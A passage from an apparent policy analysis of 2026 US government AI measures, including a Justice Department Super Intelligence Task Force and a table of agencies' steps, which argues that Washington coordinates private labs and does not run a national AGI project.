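The force's 120 days end in the first half of February 2027, with the exact date depending on whether the count starts at the announcement or the first meeting. By late 2026 the clearest follow-up was the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it coordinates prosecutions and civil cases and serves as the department's contact with Clayton's force. The Justice Department task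 force's founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign governments, criminals and companies that break the law. It also includes a request for advice on rules that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation."

### How close this comes to a national AGI project

The steps fit together loosely, and none of them orders anyone to build AGI.

| Step | Who runs it | Aim | On alignment or loss of control | Whom it binds |
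|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Energy Department | Faster science | Nothing | Federal agencies |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Pentagon | Planning for AGI | Proposals on risk and oversight | The Pentagon |
| CAISI testing | Commerce Department | Measuring dangerous capabilities | Little | Nobody, since companies volunteer |
| June 2 order | NSA and other agencies | Defense against hacking | Nothing direct | Agencies; companies volunteer |
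| NSPM-11 | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Military advantage | AI must be steerable and controllable | Agencies, and suppliers by contract |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Self-policing | Companies monitor alignment | Nobody legally |
| Super Intelligence Force | Director of national intelligence | US lead in AI | A study of "model control" | Nobody outside the government |

Someone could still argue that these steps effectively amount to a national project. The president wants the United States to stay first and has put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of coordination. The leading companies supply the military's classified networks, and many of them work with the Energy Department on a program that Trump compared to the Manhattan Project. Most importantly, officials took the most advanced public model off the market for almost three weeks, then announced that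 they had approved its return. The Pentagon had also threatened that February to use the Defense Production Act against the model's developer. On this view, the executive branch can already get much of what it wants without buying a laboratory or asking Congress, much as *Soft Nationalization* predicted.

The opposite view is that Washington only coordinates private firms. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Super Intelligence Force will not function as a research laboratory. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility," and the administration has relied on voluntary commitments even after serious accidents. The six companies that signed the accord went on competing, and none have merged their staff, chips or model weights.

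The second view fits the evidence better. A national AGI project requires the government to direct AGI development, but in 2026 the companies still decided what to train, when to pause and, in most cases, what to release. The main exception is the government's control over release, which affected both Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Officials exercised that control case by case and have not said when they would do so again.

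This leaves the United States with some of the disadvantages of a national project and few of its possible safety benefits. China can see an intelligence chief leading a force whose purpose is to keep America ahead. Yet the government has not ended the race among American laboratories, and no official has a clear duty to stop a training run that is going wrong. If the administration later took over the laboratories, it could use the secure facilities, vetting partnerships and testing methods it ordered in June, but it would still have to write most of the rules for when to stop.
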